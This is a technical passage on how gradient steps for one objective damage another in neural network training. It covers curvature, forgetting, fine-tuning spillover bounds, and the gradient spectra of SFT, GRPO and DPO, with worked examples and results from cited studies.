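Suppose B's loss falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit along A's step and has a curvature of 20 in that direction. A step of length 0.01 changes B's loss by $-0.005 + 0.001 = -0.004$. A step of length 0.1 in the same direction changes it by $-0.05 + 0.1 = +0.05$. Any step longer than 0.05 increases B's loss.

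In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measure this break-even point directly. They scale up an update computed for one loss until another loss starts to rise, and record the learning rate at which that happens. "Relative critical sharpness" is 2 divided by this learning rate. The search needs only about five or six forward passes, so it is feasible for large models.

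Kalra and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, a language model, using updates computed from mixtures of mathematics and general pretraining text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness of the pretraining loss was about ten times that of the other tasks. The curves for the tasks crossed when pretraining text made up about 70% of the mixture. They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were usually best with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but these settings lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best compromise had about 60% pretraining text, close to the predicted 70%.

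In the quadratic approximation, relative critical sharpness equals B's curvature along the update divided by the inner product of the update with B's gradient. A tenfold difference can therefore come from high curvature or from gradients that are only weakly aligned. The measurement gives a safe step size but does not distinguish between these causes.

The second-order term can be large even for the objective the step is meant to improve. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained a language model with 130 million parameters using Muon without momentum. They defined the second-order term as everything the first-order prediction leaves out, so the two terms add up to the exact change in loss. While the learning rate was constant, the second-order term typically cancelled all but 4–6% of the predicted fall in loss. Training still made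 progress over longer periods, but a second objective with similar curvature along these steps and a gradient less aligned with them would have got worse.

### Damage without conflicting gradients

Once the network has learned B well, B's gradient and the first-order term are both close to zero, so curvature determines the damage. For a total change in the weights $\Delta$, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the rise in the pretraining loss as

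$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta),$$

where $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along $\Delta$, per unit of squared distance. A fine-tuning run therefore causes little forgetting if it moves the weights a short way or moves them in directions where the pretraining loss is flat.

They tested this formula on models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on computer code. It usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but overestimated forgetting by more and more at high ones, where the weights probably move too far for a quadratic approximation. It was also less accurate for models with more pretraining.

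Lowering the curvature usually reduced forgetting. Watts and colleagues pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights that keep the loss low when they are changed slightly. The SAM models had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction. When a SAM model and a standard one were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the standard one. In OLMo-2-1B, a SAM phase late in training cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on the MetaMath dataset and by 35% on the instruction dataset Tülu-3, but it did not help on a music dataset. It also cut the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits by 40%, and conflicting gradients cannot explain that damage because rounding has no training objective.

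*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) examines the same effect in the opposite direction, where the new behaviour is at risk. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M on mixtures of new and pretraining data, then returned to pretraining data alone. At each step of this second phase, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into its first- and second-order terms. The second-order term mattered more when the mixture had contained a larger share of new data. The extra curvature lay specifically along the steps that undid the fine-tuning. The new behaviour could therefore disappear even when the two gradients did not conflict, a mechanism that theorists have also proposed for the erosion of safety training. The paper calls the share of new data "concentration", which is unrelated to the concentration of a spectrum.

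A broad objective can have a small gradient even when the abilities within it have large ones. Suppose two abilities depend on one weight $x$, with losses $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ the average loss has zero gradient because the two slopes cancel. Moving to $x = -0.1$ raises the average loss by only 0.005, but raises the first ability's loss by 0.105 and lowers the second's by 0.095. Tests that track only the average pretraining loss can miss this first-order damage.

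Because the formula squares distance, damage also depends on whether successive steps point the same way. If B's curvature is the same in every direction, 100 equal steps in the same direction cause 10,000 times the damage of a single step, while 100 mutually perpendicular steps cause only 100 times as much. As with lasting progress on A, lasting damage to B can come from a component that is small at each step but keeps the same direction. When curvature varies, distance alone is a poor guide to damage. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs with similar total movement differed widely in how much general ability they lost, and that avoiding the loss required updates to turn towards directions of lower curvature.

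### Overlap between pairs of modes

The first-order term has an exact expression in singular modes. Write $G_A = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ and $G_B = \sum_j \tau_j p_j q_j^{\top}$. Then

$$\langle G_A, G_B\rangle = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i\,\tau_j\,(u_i\cdot p_j)\,(v_i\cdot q_j).$$

The inner product of the two gradients is a sum over every pair of modes, one from A and one from B. Each pair contributes the product of its singular values, times the overlap of its output directions, times the overlap of its input directions. If either overlap is zero, the pair contributes nothing. Dividing the sum by the norms of the two gradients, where each norm is the square root of that gradient's total energy, gives their cosine, which runs from −1 to 1.

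Three pairs of gradients with norm 1 show how concentration enters:

- **Two rank-one gradients on the same mode.** The cosine is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.
- **Two rank-one gradients on orthogonal modes.** The cosine is 0, and the step has no first-order effect on B.
- **A rank-one gradient and one spread evenly over 100 modes that include it.** Each of the 100 singular values is 0.1, so that their squares add up to 1. Only one pair overlaps, and the cosine is 0.1 or −0.1.

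A broad gradient therefore interferes less with a narrow one, but two broad gradients can still interfere strongly with each other. If both are spread evenly over the same 100 modes with matching signs, the cosine is the sum of 100 terms of 0.01, which is 1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the cosine is typically about 0.1 in size.

Von Neumann's trace inequality limits the inner product of any two gradient matrices to $\sum_i \sigma_i \tau_i$ in absolute value, where $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_i$ are their singular values in descending order. Gradients with singular values (9, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3, 3) therefore have a cosine of at most about 0.65, while two gradients with identical singular values can reach 1.

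The inner product of two gradients weights each shared mode by the product of its singular values, so a few large modes can determine the sign. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the diagonal gradients of objectives A and B oppose each other in a large mode and agree in a small one. With diagonal entries (10, 1) for A and (−10, 1) for B, the cosine between the gradients is −0.98. Muon equalises the singular values, which makes the cosine between the two updates 0. The objectives still interfere, because the first-order effect on B depends on the inner product of A's update and B's original gradient, which is $-10 + 1 = -9$. A Muon step on A with learning rate $\eta$ therefore raises B's loss by about $9\eta$, and the cosine between that update and B's gradient is −0.63.

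A similar problem arises when researchers combine separately trained models by adding up their weight changes (the weights after training minus the weights before), because overlapping changes can interfere. *Model Merging* (2026) introduces a measure called Singular Task Interference, which compares the singular directions of the changes and counts directions with large singular values more heavily. The measure is zero when the directions for different tasks are orthogonal. For two rank-one changes with singular values $\sigma$ and $\tau$, it reduces to $(\sigma+\tau)\,|(u\cdot p)(v\cdot q)|$. The absolute value removes the sign, so two identical changes get the same score as two that cancel. A high score therefore shows that the tasks use the same directions, but not whether merging will harm them.

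### Randomly oriented gradients

To see what concentration does by itself, keep both spectra fixed and rotate the input and output directions of one gradient independently and at random. The inner product is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero. Its average square measures the typical size of the effect. When the sum over mode pairs is squared, the products of different pairs average to zero. What remains is the square of each pair's term. The squared overlap of two random directions averages $1/m$ in an $m$-dimensional output space and $1/n$ in an $n$-dimensional input space. Therefore

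$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle G_A, G_B\rangle^2 = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^2\tau_j^2 = \frac{\|G_A\|^2\,\|G_B\|^2}{mn}.$$

The expected squared inner product of two gradients depends on their spectra only through their Frobenius norms. It is therefore the same for two rank-one gradients as for two with completely flat spectra, if the norms are equal. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the typical cosine between the gradients is $1/4{,}096$, or about 0.0002.

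Concentrating a matrix's energy in fewer modes changes the extremes of the inner product rather than its average. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) proves this for the case in which one of the two matrices has rank one: the average squared inner product depends on the other matrix's total energy, while the maximum is the square of its largest singular value. For a matrix of norm 1, that maximum is 1 if the matrix has rank one and 0.01 if its energy is spread evenly over 100 modes.

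Large inner products are also more common for narrow gradients. In a wide layer, the inner product of two randomly oriented rank-one gradients behaves like the product of two independent normal variables, and exceeds four times its typical size in about 0.6% of cases. For two gradients spread over many modes, the inner product is close to normal and exceeds four times its typical size in only about 0.006% of cases. Most pairs of narrow gradients interfere less than the typical amount, but a few interfere far more.

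Even four times 0.0002 is tiny, so random orientation cannot produce serious first-order interference in a large layer. But real tasks are not oriented at random. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares the $r$ main input directions of different tasks' weight changes. It measures overlap as the mean squared cosine between two sets of directions. This score is 1 for identical sets and averages $r/n$ for random ones, where $n$ is the input dimension. Pairs of tasks scored 0.179 on average, and the lowest pair scored 0.130. Chance would produce a mean of 0.179 only if $r$ were nearly a fifth of $n$. The scores cover only input directions and ignore signs, so the overlap could be helpful or harmful.

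### Which inputs a step affects

The same reasoning applies to a layer's outputs. A rank-one update of norm 1 moves the output by 1 for an input of length 1 along the update's input direction. An update of the same norm spread evenly over 100 modes moves the output by only 0.1 for an input of length 1 along any of its 100 input directions. The rank-one update therefore has ten times the effect on inputs along its one direction, but no effect on inputs orthogonal to it.

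For a randomly oriented input of length 1, the average squared change in the output is $1/n$ for both updates. The narrow update changes the output a lot for a few inputs and only a little for most, while the broad one affects inputs more evenly.

These output changes lead directly to the second-order damage. In the squared-error model of a single linear layer from Davis and Drusvyatskiy, let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the inputs that B's examples supply. Putting A's step into the curvature term raises B's loss by

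$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\;\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}(v_i\cdot h_t)^2 .$$

Each mode of A's step contributes to the second-order damage to B by an amount equal to the mode's energy times the average squared component of B's inputs along its input direction. The mode's output direction does not matter, because moving a correct output in any direction makes it wrong. The first-order term, by contrast, requires overlap in both input and output directions. A's step can therefore damage B through shared input directions even when the two gradients have a cosine of exactly 0 because their output directions are perpendicular. In a deep network, output directions also matter, since later layers are more sensitive to some changes than to others.

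Suppose a layer has 1,000 input dimensions and B's inputs have an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over ten of those dimensions. The table gives the rise in B's loss, as a multiple of $\eta^2$, for steps on gradients of norm 1.

| Input directions of A's gradient | Rank one | Spread over 100 modes |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap with B | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Random orientation, on average | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
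| No overlap with B | 0 | 0 |

At its worst, the narrow step does ten times as much damage as the broad one. On average they do the same.

Some causes of a narrow gradient make overlap more likely. When A's main mode comes from the common component of a batch's inputs, the mode's input direction lies near the average input. If B's inputs have the same average, the mode affects nearly all of them. Suppose the average has length 0.5 and the deviations from it have a typical length of 1. The common direction then holds 20% of the inputs' energy. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would hold 0.024%, so a step along the common direction does about 800 times as much second-order damage in the linear model. A gradient that is narrow because of a pattern peculiar to A's data does not cause this extra damage.

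This leads to the hypothesis, testable on real networks, that a narrow gradient overwrites an existing ability when the ability depends on the gradient's main directions, and otherwise leaves the ability mostly intact. If so, narrowness should predict damage better once a study also measures this overlap. The study has to compare updates of the same length, because a narrow gradient that is also small may do little damage just because it is small.

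### A lower bound on spillover

Damage from shared directions is sometimes unavoidable. Fine-tuning on a few examples can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. For example, training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to adopt a 19th-century persona. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this "fine-tuning spillover" in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* and prove a lower bound on it under squared error.

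Their theorem uses gradients of the model's outputs, with all the weights flattened into one vector. The output gradients for the fine-tuning examples form a stack, and the space that its rows span is the "fine-tuning tangent space". For a separate set of evaluation inputs, the matrix

$$K = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[J_x^{\top}J_x\bigr]$$

measures how strongly the outputs respond to a movement of the weights, where $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the output for input $x$. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest response to any movement of length 1 within the tangent space:

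$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\; v^{\top}Kv .$$

The argument is simplest for a model that is linear in its weights. Gradient descent on the new examples can only move the weights within the tangent space. To remove initial errors with total norm $\|r_0\|$, it must move them at least $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the stack. Each unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by at least $\gamma$ on average (as a root mean square). Half the mean squared change in those outputs is therefore at least

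$$\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{2}.$$

The calculation is exact for a single fine-tuning example. Suppose the example is an input vector of length 1 and its label changes by 1. The weights then move by 1 along that vector. If the evaluation inputs have an average squared component of 0.04 in that direction, the spillover is 0.02.

In a nonlinear model, the tangent space turns as the weights move, and the outputs no longer change in proportion to the weights' movement. Awasthi and colleagues show that both effects are too small to remove the spillover if the initial errors are small enough and the derivatives change smoothly. The result is the same expression with a smaller constant. It covers "lazy" fine-tuning, in which the weights barely move and the derivatives stay nearly constant.

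Spillover measures how much the outputs change, whether they get better or worse. If the old outputs were all correct, every change is an error and the spillover equals the rise in the loss. In that case $K$ is also the Hessian of the evaluation loss, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the same curvature term that governs forgetting. Earlier work on continual learning used a related kernel formula to predict forgetting but did not prove that some forgetting must occur.

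The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the least sensitive direction in the whole tangent space. A single direction with no effect on the evaluation outputs reduces the bound to zero, even if most of the movement is along sensitive directions, so a low bound is not evidence of safety.

For linear regression, the appendix to *Local Edits, Global Spillover* gives a version that shows the role of concentration. If the fine-tuning and evaluation inputs follow normal distributions centred on zero with covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the spillover is at least a constant times

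$$\|r_0\|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1)^2}.$$

The numerator is another sum over pairs of directions, where each pair contributes the product of its two variances and its squared overlap. If the two sets of directions have random orientations in $d$ dimensions, the sum averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2/d$, which again depends on the total variances and not on how concentrated they are. However, the result applies only when the number of fine-tuning examples is well below the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1$, which is small when the variance is concentrated. For very narrow inputs, a handful of examples is enough to violate this condition.

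Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on small models with 80-dimensional inputs, including one with a self-attention layer. They first pretrained each model on two groups of inputs, A and B, which lay near six-dimensional subspaces with a controlled number of common directions. They then changed the labels of a few examples from group A and measured the effect on group B, or spillover. Spillover closely followed the overlap between the subspaces. In another test, they kept the average of group B fixed and increased its variance, which moved its inputs farther from group A on average. Spillover grew despite the greater distance. In a linear model this result is almost automatic, because the same weight change has a larger effect on larger inputs.

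They also added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. In the model with self-attention, the penalty substantially reduced the total movement, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. The bound applies to the minimum distance the weights must travel to fit the new labels, and a penalty of this kind can remove only movement beyond that minimum.

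## Do different loss functions produce different gradient spectra?

A loss function affects a layer's gradient only through the errors. In the sum $G = \sum_t \delta_t h_t^{\top}$, the inputs $h_t$ depend on the text and the current weights, whatever the loss. SFT, GRPO and DPO all raise or lower the log probabilities of tokens, so they share one formula for the error at the logits:

$$\delta_t = w_t\,(\pi_t - e_{y_t}).$$

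Here $\pi_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 in the entry for token $y_t$ and zeros elsewhere, and $w_t$ is a weight. Apart from clipping and penalty terms, the three methods differ only in the text they train on and how they weight it.

| Loss | Text | Weight $w_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | The same positive number for every token |
| GRPO | The model's own answers | The answer's advantage: positive if it scored above its group's average, negative if below |
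| DPO | Pairs of given answers | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred answer, $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one |

In the last row, $\beta$ is a constant and $m$ is the margin, which grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the frozen starting copy does. The factor $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^m)$ starts at 1/2 and approaches 0 as the margin grows.

The weights determine how much of the errors' common component survives. In SFT, the average error is the difference between the model's predictions and the reference text. If all the references share a format that the model doesn't yet use, thousands of errors point the same way and produce one large mode. GRPO samples its text from the model itself, so the average of $e_{y_t}$ equals $\pi_t$, and with equal weights the expected error would be zero. Only differences in reward leave anything over. For a prompt that the model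 solves with probability $p$, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the gradient of that probability as

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla_S - \nabla_F),$$

where $\nabla_S$ and $\nabla_F$ are the average log-probability gradients of successful and failed answers. Whatever the two kinds of answer have in common cancels. At the start of fine-tuning, SFT should therefore have a strong common component that GRPO mostly lacks.

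### SFT and GRPO at the start of training

Sehanobish and Lovering compared the two losses on Qwen2.5 models, using the same number of gradient steps for each. They used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a low-rank addition $BA$ to it. They also froze $A$, so their gradients cover only $B$. The table gives their results on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. "Efficiency" is how much of the gradient remains when the steps are added up.

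| Model and data | Effective rank, SFT / GRPO | Cosine between steps, SFT / GRPO | Efficiency, SFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 2.6 / 21.8 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.28 |
| 3B, MATH | 5.8 / 7.7 | 0.61 / −0.03 | 0.81 / 0.22 |
| 7B, MATH | 2.0 / 8.8 | 0.85 / −0.03 | 0.93 / 0.18 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 2.3 / 24.4 | 0.87 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 4.0 / 6.6 | 0.78 / −0.04 | 0.88 / 0.22 |
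| 7B, GSM8K | 1.5 / 2.7 | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.78 |
| 7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 12.6 / 5.9 | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.52 |

SFT has the lower rank in all six comparisons on base models, by a factor of 1.3 to about ten. The losses differ more clearly in their cosines. SFT steps point in similar directions, while GRPO steps are close to perpendicular except in the 7B models on GSM8K.

In the instruction-tuned model, the order of the ranks reverses. Most of the change is in SFT, where the rank rises from 1.5 to 12.6 and the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.54. Both changes would follow if the SFT gradients lost their common component. Every example pushes a base model to learn how to lay out an answer, but an instruction-tuned model already writes worked solutions. If this explanation is right, the low rank of SFT gradients depends less on the loss function than on how far the model is from the reference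 text. No experiment in the paper isolates this cause.

Sehanobish and Lovering also tested what happens when only a small subset of $B$'s entries is trained. If the steps agree, training any subset should work. If they mostly cancel, only entries whose gradients keep their sign should move far. With GRPO on GSM8K, training 10,000 random entries of the 1.5B model barely changed its accuracy, from 9.5% to 9.8%. Training 10,000 entries with consistent gradients raised it to 64.2%, slightly above full LoRA. With SFT on general instructions, training 50,000 random entries did almost as well as full LoRA.

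However, random entries also failed with SFT on GSM8K, where 5,000 random entries reached 13.2% and 5,000 selected entries reached 64.3%. The task and the number of entries therefore matter as well as the loss. The selection procedure always used gradients of the supervised loss, even when GRPO did the training. The entries that SFT pushes most consistently are therefore enough for GRPO to learn from, which shows that two losses with very different spectra can depend on the same weights.

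### Which matrix has this rank?

The paper's appendix does not make clear whether these ranks describe single layers or a stack of gradients from different steps. A stack seems more likely, because the main text treats the gradient as one flattened vector over all the entries of $B$.

A simple calculation supports this reading. Suppose the matrix is a stack of 25 gradients of equal length, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair. One mode then has an energy share of $(1+24c)/25$, and the other 24 have $(1-c)/25$ each. For the 1.5B model on GSM8K, the cosines are 0.87 for SFT and 0.08 for GRPO. They give effective ranks, computed from the squared singular values, of 2.2 and 23.7, and the reported values are 2.3 and 24.4. The efficiency, which is the length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their lengths, should be 0.94 for SFT and 0.34 for GRPO under the same assumptions, and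 the reported values are 0.93 and 0.34.

The size of the adapters also suggests that the gradient measurements do not describe individual layers. In the GRPO runs on the 7B model, $B$ had only eight columns, so no single layer's gradient could have a rank above 8, but the reported rank on MATH is 8.8. This assumes that the gradient measurements used the same adapters.

The fit is worse for some models. GRPO steps in the 3B model are nearly perpendicular, so 25 steps of equal length would give a rank near 25, but the reported ranks are 7.7 and 6.6. Unequal lengths could explain the lower ranks. GRPO's gradient is zero whenever all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, which happens often with only four answers per prompt, so a few steps may supply most of the energy. The same effect may have lowered the GRPO rank of the instruction-tuned model, which probably answers many GSM8K problems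 correctly every time.

A narrow stack matters for interference because second-order damage grows with the squared distance the weights travel. If steps are of equal length, this squared distance is proportional to the square of the efficiency. On MATH, SFT would therefore do 10 to 27 times as much damage as GRPO to an objective with the same curvature in all directions. This estimate assumes plain gradient descent, and real training runs also differ in learning rate and length, so we can't conclude from it which method causes more forgetting.

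### Concentration during RLVR

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers to each prompt, and measured the gradient matrices of individual layers throughout training. In the 1.7B model, the 32 largest modes held a growing share of the gradient energy. After a brief initial period, the effective rank and the number of modes needed for a fixed share of the energy both fell steadily. The 4B model's effective rank was higher throughout but also fell.

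In one control, they used SFT in the same setup, and the spectrum broadened slightly instead of concentrating. In the other, they kept GRPO and its sampled answers but replaced the checker's verdict with a random reward, which removed most of the increase in concentration. Training on the model's own text is therefore not enough to narrow the gradient, and the reward also has to carry information about the answers.

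This control does not show how an informative reward narrows the gradient. Successful answers may come to differ from failed ones in fewer ways, or the number of answers contributing to the gradient may change. With real rewards, the solve rate changes during training, which changes how many prompts have answers that all get the same reward and so contribute nothing to the gradient. With random rewards, nearly every group of 16 answers has mixed rewards throughout training. A control that held the number of contributing answers constant would separate these explanations.

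Chen and colleagues also built an optimizer, Ares, that keeps at most 64 leading modes of each gradient and passes the result to an Adam-style update. With GRPO, the 4B model averaged 38.5% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks using Ares, compared with 35.8% using AdamW, a standard version of Adam. The discarded modes were evidently not needed for learning here. By contrast, training stalled in Song and colleagues' experiments when steps were confined to the directions of steepest curvature, but those directions differ from the leading singular modes. Ares also rescales every entry separately after the truncation, so the final update can have many more modes than the truncated gradient.

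### Do the two findings conflict?

Sehanobish and Lovering call SFT gradients low-rank and GRPO gradients high-rank, while Chen and colleagues describe SFT gradients as far less concentrated than RLVR gradients. These findings would contradict each other if both studies described the same matrix at the same point in training.

The two papers probably measured different matrices, so both could be right. SFT's layer gradients could have broad spectra and barely change between steps, while GRPO's could have a few strong modes at each step that keep changing direction.

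The timing also differs, since Sehanobish and Lovering measured gradients at the start of training and Chen and colleagues report trends over a whole run. Even for a single kind of matrix, SFT gradients could start narrow and broaden as the common error disappears, while GRPO gradients start broad and narrow. The slight broadening that Chen and colleagues saw under SFT fits this account. The two studies also used different models, numbers of answers per prompt and trained parameters, so the disagreement could have several causes. Measuring layer spectra and stacks for both losses at the same checkpoints would resolve it.

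The claim that SFT gradients are much less concentrated is the weakest part of the comparison. Chen and colleagues support it by showing that Ares gains little over AdamW under SFT (35.3% against 34.8%). But Ares discards everything beyond the leading modes, which should have hurt training if SFT depended on a broad spectrum. Instead, the two optimizers had nearly identical loss curves. This result is at least as consistent with the useful part of SFT gradients also lying in a few dozen modes.

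### Cancellation in DPO

DPO subtracts the gradient of the rejected answer's log probability from that of the preferred answer. Suppose the preferred answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Both answers have the same tokens in the same context up to the last word, so the gradients for those tokens are identical and cancel exactly, leaving only the gradients for the city names.

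After the answers diverge, their gradients cancel only partially. In "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital", for example, the last three words are the same but follow different text, so the model's predictions and hidden states differ. The terms that don't cancel also backpropagate through attention to earlier positions, including those where the answers agree.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the sparsity of DPO and SFT gradients in five models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B, on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. In a representative DPO gradient, 91–95% of the entries were near zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT on the preferred answers alone.

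Part of this gap may come from scale. The DPO gradient, as they define it, includes the factor $\beta$, commonly set to 0.1, and the SFT gradient does not. If the same absolute cutoff for "near zero" applies to both, multiplying by $\beta$ moves entries below it without any cancellation. A cutoff relative to each gradient's size would avoid this problem.

### Sparse entries and low rank

A matrix with mostly zero entries need not have low rank. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix is 99.9% zeros, but its rank is 1,000 and its singular values are all equal. A matrix of the same size filled with ones has rank one. Rotating the coordinates in which the weights are written can change how many entries are zero without changing the singular values.

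Cancellation in DPO can raise or lower the gradient's rank. It leaves fewer loss terms, which lowers the rank if only a handful of tokens remain. But it also removes what the two answers have in common, and common components produce the largest modes. In the earlier example of a batch with 10,000 tokens, the common mode had a singular value of 500 and the rest of the gradient had a total size of 100. If cancellation reduced the common mode to 50 and left the rest unchanged, the gradient would be smaller and less concentrated in the common mode, whose share of the energy would fall from 96% to 20%.

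DPO also has another kind of sparsity, which relates more directly to the spectrum of a stack. It gives almost no weight to pairs with a large margin, so a few difficult pairs come to dominate training. Sasaki and Sato summed each pair's weight over time. In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of pairs held 12% of the total weight after one epoch and 52% after three.

Their theory linearises the model around its starting weights and assumes that some weight change can satisfy every pair. The direction of the total change then approaches a unit vector $u$ that depends only on $s$ "support pairs". Each support pair's gradient has the same component $\gamma$ along $u$, so their sum has length at least $s\gamma$. The length of the sum also cannot exceed $\sqrt{s\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of all the pairs' gradients. Therefore

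$$s \le \lambda/\gamma^2.$$

For 100 pairs, this bound was 14 in GPT-2 Small and 11 in GPT-2 Medium. The total change is then a combination of at most 14 pair gradients. Each pair gradient can still have high rank within a layer because each pair contains many tokens.

Sasaki and Sato then asked whether DPO reduces interference between tasks. They computed the inner product of one preference task's update direction with another task's average gradient, using two sizes of GPT-2 and two pairs of tasks. The inner products were 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for SFT. Unlike cosines, however, they depend on the length of the average gradient. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\beta$ in DPO's gradient would alone make them ten times smaller.

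Sasaki and Sato call the quantity "interference", but all the reported values are positive. With their definitions, a positive value means that, in the linear approximation, a step for the first task helps the second task by raising its average margin.

Two of their other measurements do not have the scale problem. The first compares the 1% of entries with the largest average gradients in each task. The entries shared by two tasks made up 11–25% of all the entries in either set for DPO and 49–68% for SFT. Random sets would overlap by about 0.5%, so even the DPO tasks share many of the weights with the largest gradients. The second is the performance lost when separately trained models are merged by adding their weight changes. This loss was two to four times smaller for DPO than for SFT, a much more modest advantage than the inner products suggest.

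### Rank-one updates from failure-weighted policy gradients

In GRPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero, so successes and failures have equal total weight. Some variants weight them unequally to keep the model exploring. Decugis and colleagues studied the effect of this weighting by dividing negative advantages by a number $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ doubles the weight of failures. Large values of $\delta$ remove failures from the gradient, and the method becomes SFT on the model's own correct answers.

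Giving failures more weight can lock the output layer's update into a single mode. Consider the row $w_j$ of the output matrix for a token $j$ that the model almost never samples. Every time the model lowers the probability of a sampled token, the softmax function raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities, and every time it raises the sampled token, the others fall. For token $j$, the net push on the score is

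$$-\Bigl(\sum_i A_i\Bigr)\pi(j),$$

where $A_i$ are the advantages and $\pi(j)$ is the token's probability. When the advantages sum to zero, the pushes cancel. When failures outweigh successes, the sum is negative and every rare token gets a small push upwards.

With plain gradient descent, this push is negligible because $\pi(j)$ is tiny. Adam divides each entry's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which removes the factor $\pi(j)$. The row then changes by approximately

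$$\Delta w_j \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i A_i\Bigr)\operatorname{sign}(\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. The right-hand side does not depend on $j$, so all the rare tokens' rows change by the same vector, and together those changes form a matrix of rank one. If a model has 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a batch uses only 5,000 of them, the other 145,000 rows hold about 97% of the energy of an update whose entries all have the same size. Adam also adds a small constant to its divisor, so the argument fails for tokens whose gradients are smaller than that constant.

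Decugis and colleagues observed this collapse in Qwen2.5 7B when they gave failures too much weight. The step then contains little information about what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. It raises the probability of rare tokens and makes the model's output more random. Moderate failure weighting was still useful, and their 7B runs used $\delta$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Giving successes more weight instead made the output less and less varied. They attribute this to the hidden states of correct answers being more alike than those of failures, so that training keeps pushing in the same few directions.

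The rank-one update is narrow, but its direction makes it harmful. Its input direction follows the signs of the average hidden state, so it overlaps with the component that nearly all inputs share and affects the model's output on almost any prompt. Unbalanced advantages in the loss and the Adam optimizer produce this update together, and neither would produce it alone.

### Value learning and policy gradients

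Older forms of deep reinforcement learning often train a network to predict the future reward from each state of a game or other environment. Temporal difference (TD) learning uses the network's own prediction for the next state as part of the target. Interference can arise within this single objective, because an update for one state also changes the predictions for others.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues measured this with "update rank" in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The procedure takes a training step on one state, records how the network's predictions change at a whole set of states, restores the weights and repeats the process for the next state. The results form a matrix with one row per updated state, and the update rank is the rank of this matrix. For a small gradient step on a squared error, the entry for an update on state $i$ and a prediction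 at state $j$ is approximately

$$M_{ij} = -\eta\, r_i K_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ is the prediction error at state $i$ and $K$ is the kernel matrix of the predictions' gradients. If no error is zero, $M$ has the same rank as $K$. Update rank therefore belongs with the spectra of stacks and does not describe any single layer's gradient.

With an update rank of 1, every update changes the predictions in the same pattern across states, up to size and sign. Learning about one state then transfers to the others, which helps if their errors have compatible signs and harms them otherwise. If updates affect only their own state, $K$ is diagonal and the rank equals the number of states. The network then behaves like a lookup table, with no interference and no generalisation. A high rank does not guarantee this, though. The kernel

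$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has full rank, but with equal learning rates, each update changes the other state's prediction half as much as its own.

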